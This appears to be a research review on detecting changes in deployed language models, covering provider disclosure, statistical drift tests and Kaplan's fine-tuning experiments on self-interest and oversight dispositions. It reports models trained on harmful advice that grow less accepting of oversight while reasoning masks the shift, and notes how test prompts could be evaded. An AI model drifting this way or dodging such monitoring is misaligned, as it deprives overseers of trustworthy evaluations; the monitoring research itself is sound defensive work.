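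The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Six of the hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks met two. The individual answers are more informative than the averages, partly because a provider can earn up to three points for a numerical answer, such as the number of days' notice before it retires a model, but only one for letting outsiders trace a response to an evaluation.

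| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| A version or date in the model's name | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
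| The snapshot behind the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

Most providers publish safety results, often at length. GPT-5, one of the best documented models in the sample, has a forty-page report with results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". However, customers request snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

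Even an exact model name in the report would not prove that the model tested is the one being served, because the name returned with each answer is only the provider's own statement. No provider in the sample offers a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an answer are the ones it evaluated.

Replicate offers the closest equivalent to a serial number. It identifies each version of a model by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so any change to them produces a different code. A tester can record the hash with the baseline and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that linking the model tested to the model served is technically possible, though the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

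One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. A low score means the evidence was not public, which does not show that the company has poor internal records or has misled anyone. Meta's API had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

### When a change should lead to disclosure or a new evaluation

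AI rules often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this wording with three triggers, each with its own duty.

- **Capability trigger:** the update moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or gives the model a dangerous ability it lacked. The provider repeats the full evaluation.
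- **Drift trigger:** the answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The provider updates its documentation.
- **Component trigger:** the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, document search, routing rule, tool, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or computing budget for answers. It logs and discloses the change within a fixed period, whatever the measured effect.

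The component trigger resembles the lists of tests that physicists draw up for each type of linac repair, because in both cases the event alone requires action. It would cover a classifier change that a fixed set of prompts might miss because it affects only a rare kind of request. The other two triggers need numerical thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to regulators. They also expect some providers to tune their models to the reference questions while behavior drifts elsewhere. Changing the questions and keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it.

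All three triggers rely on the provider to notice a change and report it. Several research groups have studied how an outsider could detect a change without the provider's help.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking whether the served model is the tested one as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts on two occasions, or from a host and a trusted copy of the model. The test assumes that both samples come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis) and measures how poorly the data fit that assumption.

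Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the model is unchanged, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as two old answers resemble each other. For any one prompt the statistic is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are answers from the first sample, z and z′ are answers from the second, k is the number of matching positions (rescaled), and E is the average over pairs. The result is close to zero if the samples are alike and grows as they separate.

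With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect the mildest compression. It also detected that a small Llama model had been fine-tuned on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia passages, so the prompts do not have to relate to the subject of the change.

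Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of the eleven differed more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost would add up for a business that checked many endpoints every hour.

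### Log-probability tracking

A model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These log probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token, because a token's probability can fall from 60% to 50% without visibly changing most answers.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues built on this works as follows. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 candidates that the API returns. The figures vary slightly from one identical request to the next, because the provider processes requests in batches and spreads them over different chips. The tester therefore repeats the request and averages the figures for each candidate. A later set of requests gives a second set of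 averages, and the test statistic is the mean absolute difference between them:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second sets. Suppose there are three candidates, with averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −2.4 in the first set and −0.8, −1.0 and −2.3 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so S is 0.2.

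To find out whether 0.2 is more than noise, the tester mixes the two sets of responses, splits them at random into two new groups, and calculates S again. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If 3 splits in 1,000 reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights, in amounts from tiny to severe. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

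| Method | AUC | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is beyond doubt. Log-probability tracking was also better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing needed half of the weights to be deleted. All three methods had trouble detecting a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which alters the weights far less.

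The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Because they had no record of the true changes, they set a strict alarm. It compared each day's responses with the previous day's and went off only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The strict rule should keep false alarms rare, but it probably missed small changes, so the true number may be higher.

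Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. The provider totals give about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year at the companies that mainly serve open-weight models, against about 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. The second rate is based on only three changes, none of them at OpenAI. Published weights evidently do not guarantee a stable service, since the host can still change the precision, the software or the chips.

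Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about the earlier changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints do not return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that GPT-5.4 supplies them only when the customer turns reasoning off. A business that runs the model with reasoning on would therefore have to test it with reasoning off.

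### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At temperature zero the software picks the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights rarely alters it. But if two tokens are tied for first place, either may appear, and even a tiny change can break the tie. The paper calls prompts that produce such ties border inputs. It proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change falls to zero on an ordinary prompt, but grows without limit for almost any change on a border input.

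Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. This is probably because computers round the numbers and the calculation varies slightly between runs. To find ties, the tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples answers to these prompts many times to record a baseline.

The null hypothesis is that the set of possible first tokens is the same as before. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. With k tied tokens, n<sub>1</sub> baseline answers and n<sub>2</sub> new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

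k(1 − 1/k)<sup>n<sub>1</sub></sup> + k(1 − 1/k)<sup>n<sub>2</sub></sup>

With two tied tokens, 50 baseline answers and 3 new ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, so the three new answers will all match by chance 25% of the time. The version the researchers tested therefore uses five prompts, measures how far the answer frequencies have moved on each, and averages the results.

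On altered variants of nine small models, this version reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper where an API supports it.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes, one of which matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. That match is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but the researchers could not confirm the other seven changes in the same way.

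Newer models may be harder to test like this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out the temperature setting, and the models always reason before they answer. For some reasoning models, the tester can use the first word of the visible reasoning instead, but this failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the reasoning. A provider testing its own service avoids these difficulties because it can read the log probabilities directly.

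### A seal on the machine

Both low-cost methods can detect a change but cannot show whether it affects the model's behavior. Similarly, a physicist who finds a broken seal on a machine's cover knows that someone has opened the machine but has to measure the beam to learn whether the dose has changed. Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new chips. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the returned tokens were different but their probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to danger, because a harmless software update might shift the probabilities more than a small amount of harmful fine-tuning would.

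A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model needs a test that ignores legitimate updates. *KBF* (2026) describes such a test, which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. In a trial, the test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a reseller substitutes the cheaper model for only some requests, by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings. Such tests are better at establishing identity, but because they tolerate changes to the system prompt, they could miss a change that weakens the model's safeguards.

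A test that finds no change is also limited evidence that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a model equality test does not certify that the seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so a provider could switch the classifier off without changing the reply. A test of the first token also misses changes that appear only later in an answer. A provider that recognized the test prompts could also keep sending them to the old model, though it would risk its reputation if customers found out.

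A customer following the illustrative schedule could run one of these tests every hour, and run the short panel immediately after any alarm as well as once a day.

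## How small a change a recurring test can detect

The short panel can detect a change in a model's refusals only if the change is larger than the panel's noise. Every panel in the illustrative schedule meets the rule that two standard deviations of repeated measurements must be less than the tolerance, but meeting this rule does not ensure that a test will detect a real change.

Klein and colleagues distinguish three properties of a measuring device. Precision is the smallest step it can display. Repeatability is how closely its readings agree when the beam and setup are unchanged. Uncertainty is how far a reading may lie from a defined standard. In their example, a dosimeter, which measures radiation dose, displays steps of 0.01%, repeats its readings to within about 0.05%, and has an uncertainty of 1.5% in absolute dose. The rule concerns repeatability, which matters most for a constancy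 test. The physicist estimates it from three or more consecutive readings.

For a model, the tester can estimate the scatter in advance. If the model refuses a share p of requests and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of the refusal rate over n probes is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a 95% refusal rate, two standard deviations for the daily panel's 200 probes are about 3.1 percentage points. That is well within the panel's tolerance of 5 points, but the panel would fail the rule if the tolerance were 3 points. With 400 probes, two standard deviations would be about 2.2 points, and the panel would pass even with the 3-point tolerance.

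### Reliable detection takes more probes

A panel that passes this rule seldom raises an alarm because of noise, but it may still miss a real change. Suppose the tolerance is 3 points and the true refusal rate falls from 95% to 92%. The readings then scatter around 92%, so about half of them stay within the tolerance. More probes narrow the scatter but don't change that share, so the tolerance has to be smaller than the change the tester wants to catch.

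The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest change that reaches this power is the minimum detectable drift. If each run uses its own random set of probes, the number needed in each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 95% and 92%, n is about 1,050. With the 400 probes that satisfied the two-standard-deviation rule, the test would detect the change only about 41% of the time. Smaller changes require many more probes because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points takes about 3,800 probes per run.

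By the same reasoning, a fall in the refusal rate under the illustrative schedule has an 80% chance of crossing the tolerance once it reaches about 7 points on the daily panel, 2.5 points on the monthly panel and 1.2 points on the yearly one. This assumes that the tester knows the baseline precisely. A 7-point fall means that the model answers 12 harmful requests in a hundred instead of 5, so the daily panel reliably detects only changes that more than double the number of harmful answers.

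These formulas assume that scores follow a normal curve, which is a poor approximation for small panels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual error bars for language-model tests are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. For a category with 20 or 50 probes, the tester should calculate the exact binomial probabilities instead.

### What pairing saves

A tester can use fewer probes by giving the old and new versions the same ones. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so if each version gets its own set, one set may be harder by chance, which adds noise to the comparison.

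With yes-or-no outcomes, the noise in a paired comparison comes only from the probes whose outcome flips. Suppose that after an update, 4% of the probes flip from refusal to answer and 1% flip the other way, so that the refusal rate falls by 3 points. The number of probes needed is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 − 0.03²) / 0.03²

or about 430 instead of 1,050. The saving depends on how consistently the model treats each request. If the old and new answers had nothing to do with each other, about 12% of the probes would flip and pairing would save nothing.

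Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula, which also allows the tester to ask each question several times:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

The change to detect is δ. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the two versions' expected scores varies from question to question, and σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² measure how much each version's answers to the same question vary. K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of answers each version gives per question. In one of Miller's examples, with no variation between repeated answers, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. In another, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would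 help little, because it does not reduce ω².

Successive versions of a deployed model are often more alike than the two models in Miller's example. If they are nearly identical, ω² is close to zero, and repeated answers to the same questions can make the comparison very precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports supporting evidence from many pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the models' varying answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models' scores must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. A difference must be about 1.4 times larger to be detected 80% of the time rather than half the time.

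Repeating questions improves precision only for the questions on the panel. A provider that asks 100 harmful questions 50 times each may learn with high precision that the model still refuses them, but it will know much less about how the model responds to other harmful requests.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because this changes the behavior under test, and customers may use a different setting. It can also make the measurement less precise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the model at temperature zero always answers correctly if its chance of doing so was 60%, and never does if its chance was 40%. This triples the smallest variance that the tester can reach by repeating questions.

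All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a panel contains the same request in ten languages, the ten results will tend to rise and fall together, so the tester learns less than from ten unrelated requests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as many questions.

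### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan applied these methods to safety-related behavior and measured how small a change the resulting test could detect. Each stem is a question about one disposition, or tendency to behave in a particular way. Another model rewrote each stem in six ways, and each version is called a probe. Because answers to the six versions are related, Kaplan counted stems rather than probes as independent.

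There were three sets of questions. The self-interest set had 30 stems (180 probes) and tested whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require. The oversight set also had 30 stems and tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third set contained 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate language model, the classifier, labelled each answer as aligned or not aligned.

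Kaplan used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can run with reasoning on or off, while Llama has no separate reasoning phase. To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Some copies were trained only on correct answers. For the others, a fixed share of the training answers, called the dose, gave subtly harmful advice.

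Kaplan used the copy trained only on correct advice as the reference, because fine-tuning alone can weaken safety. Even after fine-tuning on entirely correct advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. If Kaplan had compared the harmful copies with the original models, part of the apparent effect of the bad advice would have come from fine-tuning itself.

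In the null test, each configuration answered every probe twice, with nothing changed in between. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points in either direction. The signed differences averaged 0.6 points over 40 configurations, so the test showed no marked bias upward or downward. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then had the classifier label 600 answers a second time, and 98.5% got the same label. In the self-interest comparisons for which Kaplan separated the sources of variability, the classifier caused between 2% and 16% of it, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. A better classifier would therefore improve precision very little. Adding stems would improve it steadily, though halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems.

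Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift for comparisons that showed little or no change:

| Configuration | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 points | 5.2–5.7 points | 11.1–14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 points | 8.6–8.7 points | 21.7–23.3 points |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 points | 7.6–11.3 points | 19.6–20.5 points |

On self-interest, the test can detect the smallest changes in Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its score therefore varies little by chance. Llama's score varies more because it gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time. The harmful-request set is the least sensitive because it has only 35 questions. The test would probably miss a 10-point fall in the refusal rate, although refusal is the behavior that most safety tests try to measure.

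A null result is more useful when reported with a limit on how much drift the test could have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In one comparison with a measured drift of −1.2 points, the bound was about 3 points either way. For the copy of Llama trained on correct advice, it was 8.6 points, so that test could not rule out a sizable change. A daily report of "no drift detected" should include this bound.

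Adding questions to a run does not reduce noise that shifts the whole run. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Much of this variation came from answers in which the model misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded those answers, one difference of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3. A provider should therefore spread the runs of its null test over different days and servers, or it will underestimate the noise in its daily readings.

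### Drift that appears only with reasoning off

Kaplan's main result concerns the same fine-tuned copies of Qwen under two settings. The drift figures are changes in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, relative to the copy trained on correct advice. The last two rows show how often each copy gave harmful answers to medical questions outside its training data.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
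|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Kaplan could not detect any drift with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same weights gave about 30 points fewer aligned answers. The reasoning-on comparison involved different servers, which could hide a change of a few points but not one of 30. Llama drifted by about 19 points with the same share of harmful answers.

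Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt) using another group's published code. At the 75% dose, Qwen's internal measure of power-seeking had shifted 71% as far as it did at 100%. Self-interest drift with reasoning off was also at 71% of its full size. This supports the view that the weights had changed and that reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers. However, the internal measure is not specific to harm, since training on correct advice alone shifted it about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content.

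A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, self-interest drift was about 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off partway. In another run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and the drift fell from 23 points to 15. This result is uncertain because most of the differences between filler and no reasoning were within the noise.

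One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this, but Kaplan did not do it. Another explanation is that when the model reasons, its original safety training can override what it has just learned. Part of the effect also comes from the scale, because reasoning brings every copy closer to 100% aligned and leaves less room for differences, though this could not hide a drift of 30 points.

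A provider needs a separate baseline and test for each reasoning setting it offers. If customers can switch reasoning off, passing with it on is weak evidence about the service they get with it off. A provider that always leaves reasoning on has good reason to test with it off too, because that test may reveal a change in the weights that the usual test misses. The schedule must also state how to handle attempts in which the model runs out of tokens before answering. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded such attempts and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

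The size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown, and Kaplan had only one training run for most of the doses. The results also support scoring each kind of behavior separately. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall change was 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### False alarms and control charts

Testing each setting separately increases the number of false alarms. A provider that tests five types of harm in five languages, with reasoning on and off, has 50 measures to check each day. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the provider gets an average of 2.5 a day when nothing has changed. Staff who investigate two or three false alarms every morning will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

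Radiotherapy physicists have borrowed the control chart from manufacturing. It plots successive readings around a center line that marks their average. According to *Preliminary Retrospective Analysis of Daily Tomotherapy Output Constancy Checks*, the chart is meant to separate random errors from systematic ones, so that staff do not adjust a machine in response to noise. *Retrospective analysis of linear accelerator output constancy checks using process control techniques* applies control charts to linac output. *Development and long‐term stability of a comprehensive daily QA program* applies them to 202 daily measurements from a proton therapy machine over ten months. The control limits in that paper lie three standard deviations above and below the average, and 99.73% of readings should fall between them if the readings are normally distributed.

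With three-sigma limits, each of the 50 measures has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm on any day, so the provider would get about one false alarm a week. If the staff repeat the affected test at once and act only when it fails twice, false alarms become very rare, provided the two runs are independent. They may not be, because a fault in the server could easily affect both.

Control limits, unlike tolerances, come from the system's past readings and mark what is unusual for that system. A reading outside the control limits but within the tolerance therefore calls only for inspection. If the control limits are wider than the tolerance, the test is too noisy for its purpose.

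Wider limits also delay detection. For the daily panel of 200 probes, the three-sigma limits are about 4.6 points from a baseline of 95%. If the true rate fell by 1.5 points, or about one standard deviation, the daily reading would cross the lower limit on only 2.3% of days, and the first alarm would take 44 days on average. If the provider instead charted weekly averages, with three-sigma limits calculated for those averages, the average wait would be about 19 days. It should still chart the daily readings so that it can catch a sudden large failure before the end of the week.

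Testing repeatedly as data accumulate is a less obvious source of false alarms. A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate if it is run once. Rerunning it after every new answer and stopping at the first alarm raises that rate, because each run is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried this practice on streams of scores from an AI judge and got false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

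Li uses a method that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a series of bets with a starting stake of 1. Each bet wins if the new score departs from the baseline in a chosen direction. The tester raises an alarm if the stake reaches 10. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the stake tends not to grow, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. Tracking several measures requires a higher threshold. In Li's trial, the method raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

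Standard software settings can also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. The population stability index, a measure popular in finance, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. Its usual threshold is the same for any sample size. Singh also recommends a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of measures, and reports that it reduces false alarms but makes detectors miss more real changes. However, the paper's detailed false-alarm counts are the same with and without the correction, so they do not show this reduction.

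### Failures too rare for a panel

A panel can easily miss a dangerous failure that occurs once in many thousands of requests. If each probe independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n probes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when no probe fails.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. The rule gives an upper limit on how common a side effect is, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that treating this limit as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

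A thousand probes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the true rate is one in a million, a service that receives 10 million requests like these probes each day would fail about ten times a day, but a panel of 1,000 probes would have only about a 0.1% chance of detecting a failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million probes.

The daily refusal check in the illustrative schedule has only 20 requests, too few for the approximation. If the model refuses all 20, the exact upper limit is about 14%. Repeating the check daily for a year gives 7,300 passes, but all on the same 20 requests.

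Changes in rare failures are just as hard to detect. Kaplan estimates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. If a provider runs 2,000 probes in each monthly check, the rate could more than double between two checks and the provider would often miss it.

The tester can improve the odds of detecting a rare failure by choosing requests on which the model is more likely to fail. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary requests but once in a hundred requests that use a particular trick, 300 probes with that trick have a 95% chance of revealing it. The tester has to know the trick, so this works best for failures that someone has already found. The measured failure rate applies only to those requests, so to estimate harm in use, the provider would need to know how often customers send them.

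### When the AI judge changes

A physicist can send a dosimeter to a laboratory to compare it with a known dose. Testers of language models usually rely on an AI judge, which is harder to calibrate and may change. Repeatability alone is not enough, as Kaplan's results show. The classifier almost always gave the same label twice, but a similar check on medical advice labeled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful.

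A judge's failure to catch some harmful answers matters less in a constancy test than in a safety evaluation. If the judge misses the same kinds of harmful answer before and after an update, much of the error cancels in the comparison. Kaplan therefore argues that the judge need not be more capable than the model under test. The argument fails if the judge changes between the two measurements, or if the drift occurs only in the kinds of answer the judge misses. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test.

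*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that has run for more than six months at the retailer Target. Every four hours, an AI judge scores product recommendations from 1 to 10. The paper warns that the provider could replace the model behind the judge's endpoint without notice. An adjustment to the judge's prompt, made for OpenAI's o3, lowered o3's AUC, here its ability to tell poor recommendations from acceptable ones, from 0.871 to 0.829. The same adjustment lowered GPT-5's AUC from 0.836 to 0.528, which is close to guessing.

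Nesen and colleagues therefore added two checks on the scores. One compares each run with the average of the previous seven days and warns if the score drops by at least 1.5 points or the share of flagged recommendations rises by at least 15 percentage points. A drop of 2.5 points or a rise of 25 percentage points triggers a critical alert. The other check detects gradual decline by comparing the seven-day average with the 30-day average, and warns at a gap of 1 point or 10 percentage points.

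The second check can miss a slow decline because its recent baseline falls along with the score. If the score falls steadily by 0.05 points a day, the two averages stay less than 0.6 points apart, and neither score check would issue a warning even after the score had fallen by 3 points in two months. The thresholds are the operators' initial judgments, and the researchers have not yet measured the false-alarm rate or the delay before detection.

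Both checks follow scores from live recommendations, so a fall could mean the recommendations had become worse or the judge had become stricter. Nesen and colleagues plan to tell these apart by also rescoring a fixed set of examples periodically. Li tested this kind of rescoring with anchors, stored answers that people have already graded, and tracked the gap between the judge's current grades and the human ones.

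In Li's main trial, the judge regraded one of 200 stored answers, called anchors, after every five live items. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly higher on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the replacement in all 60 runs, typically after about 100 regraded anchors. With 50 anchors and less frequent regrading, it detected the replacement in only 7% of runs. A provider that regrades a few dozen anchors each month would probably miss a change of this size.

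Regrading also has to detect a change in the judge as quickly as the main test does. When Li simulated a much stricter judge and used the smaller set of anchors, the main test raised its alarm first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and frequent regrading, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in every run. On a second dataset, even the larger set led to a few mistakes. Waiting for more anchor results before attributing the change can reduce these mistakes, but a provider should not delay its response to dangerous answers in the meantime.

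A provider can keep the same judge by running an open-weight model on its own computers and leaving the weights and prompt fixed. But *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the cases it grades change. A judge that works well on English questions about medicines may do poorly once users ask in another language or about a new drug. Old anchors would not reveal this, so people also need to grade a sample of recent answers and compare their grades with the judge's.

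## Choosing tests by ranking the ways a system can fail

Expert graders, large panels and separate tests for each reasoning setting all cost money, so a provider has to decide which failures to use them on. Radiotherapy departments faced the same problem. Huq and colleagues note that the 2009 linac tables listed over 60% more daily, monthly and annual checks than the 1994 ones, and that overwork has contributed to serious errors in many radiotherapy incidents.

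Most of these checks concerned the machines, but reviews of incidents had found that errors came far more often from the overall process than from isolated faults in hardware or planning software. For example, if a doctor misreads the scan, even a perfectly calibrated linac will irradiate the wrong place. Task Group 100 therefore adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from industry that lists the ways each step of a process can fail and ranks them by risk. In its report, the group applies the method to intensity-modulated treatment, which varies the beam's strength across the tumor.

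### From a process map to a choice of controls

The group began with a process map, a diagram of the steps from entering the patient's details to the last treatment session. It had 12 stages and 91 steps. The group left out steps that exist only to check other steps, such as routine linac tests, because the analysis should show whether they were needed.

For each step, the members then listed everything they thought could go wrong, with its causes and consequences. They found 216 failure modes, 53 of them in treatment planning.

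They gave each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

| Score | Occurrence (O): how often it happens | Severity (S): effect on the patient | Lack of detectability (D): how often it goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | None | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited side effects or underdose | 2% |
| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious side effects or underdose | 10% |
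| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = O × S × D

The score ranges from 1 to 1,000. The members scored each failure as if the department had no quality checks. Otherwise, a dangerous fault that a routine test reliably catches would look harmless, and the department might drop the test.

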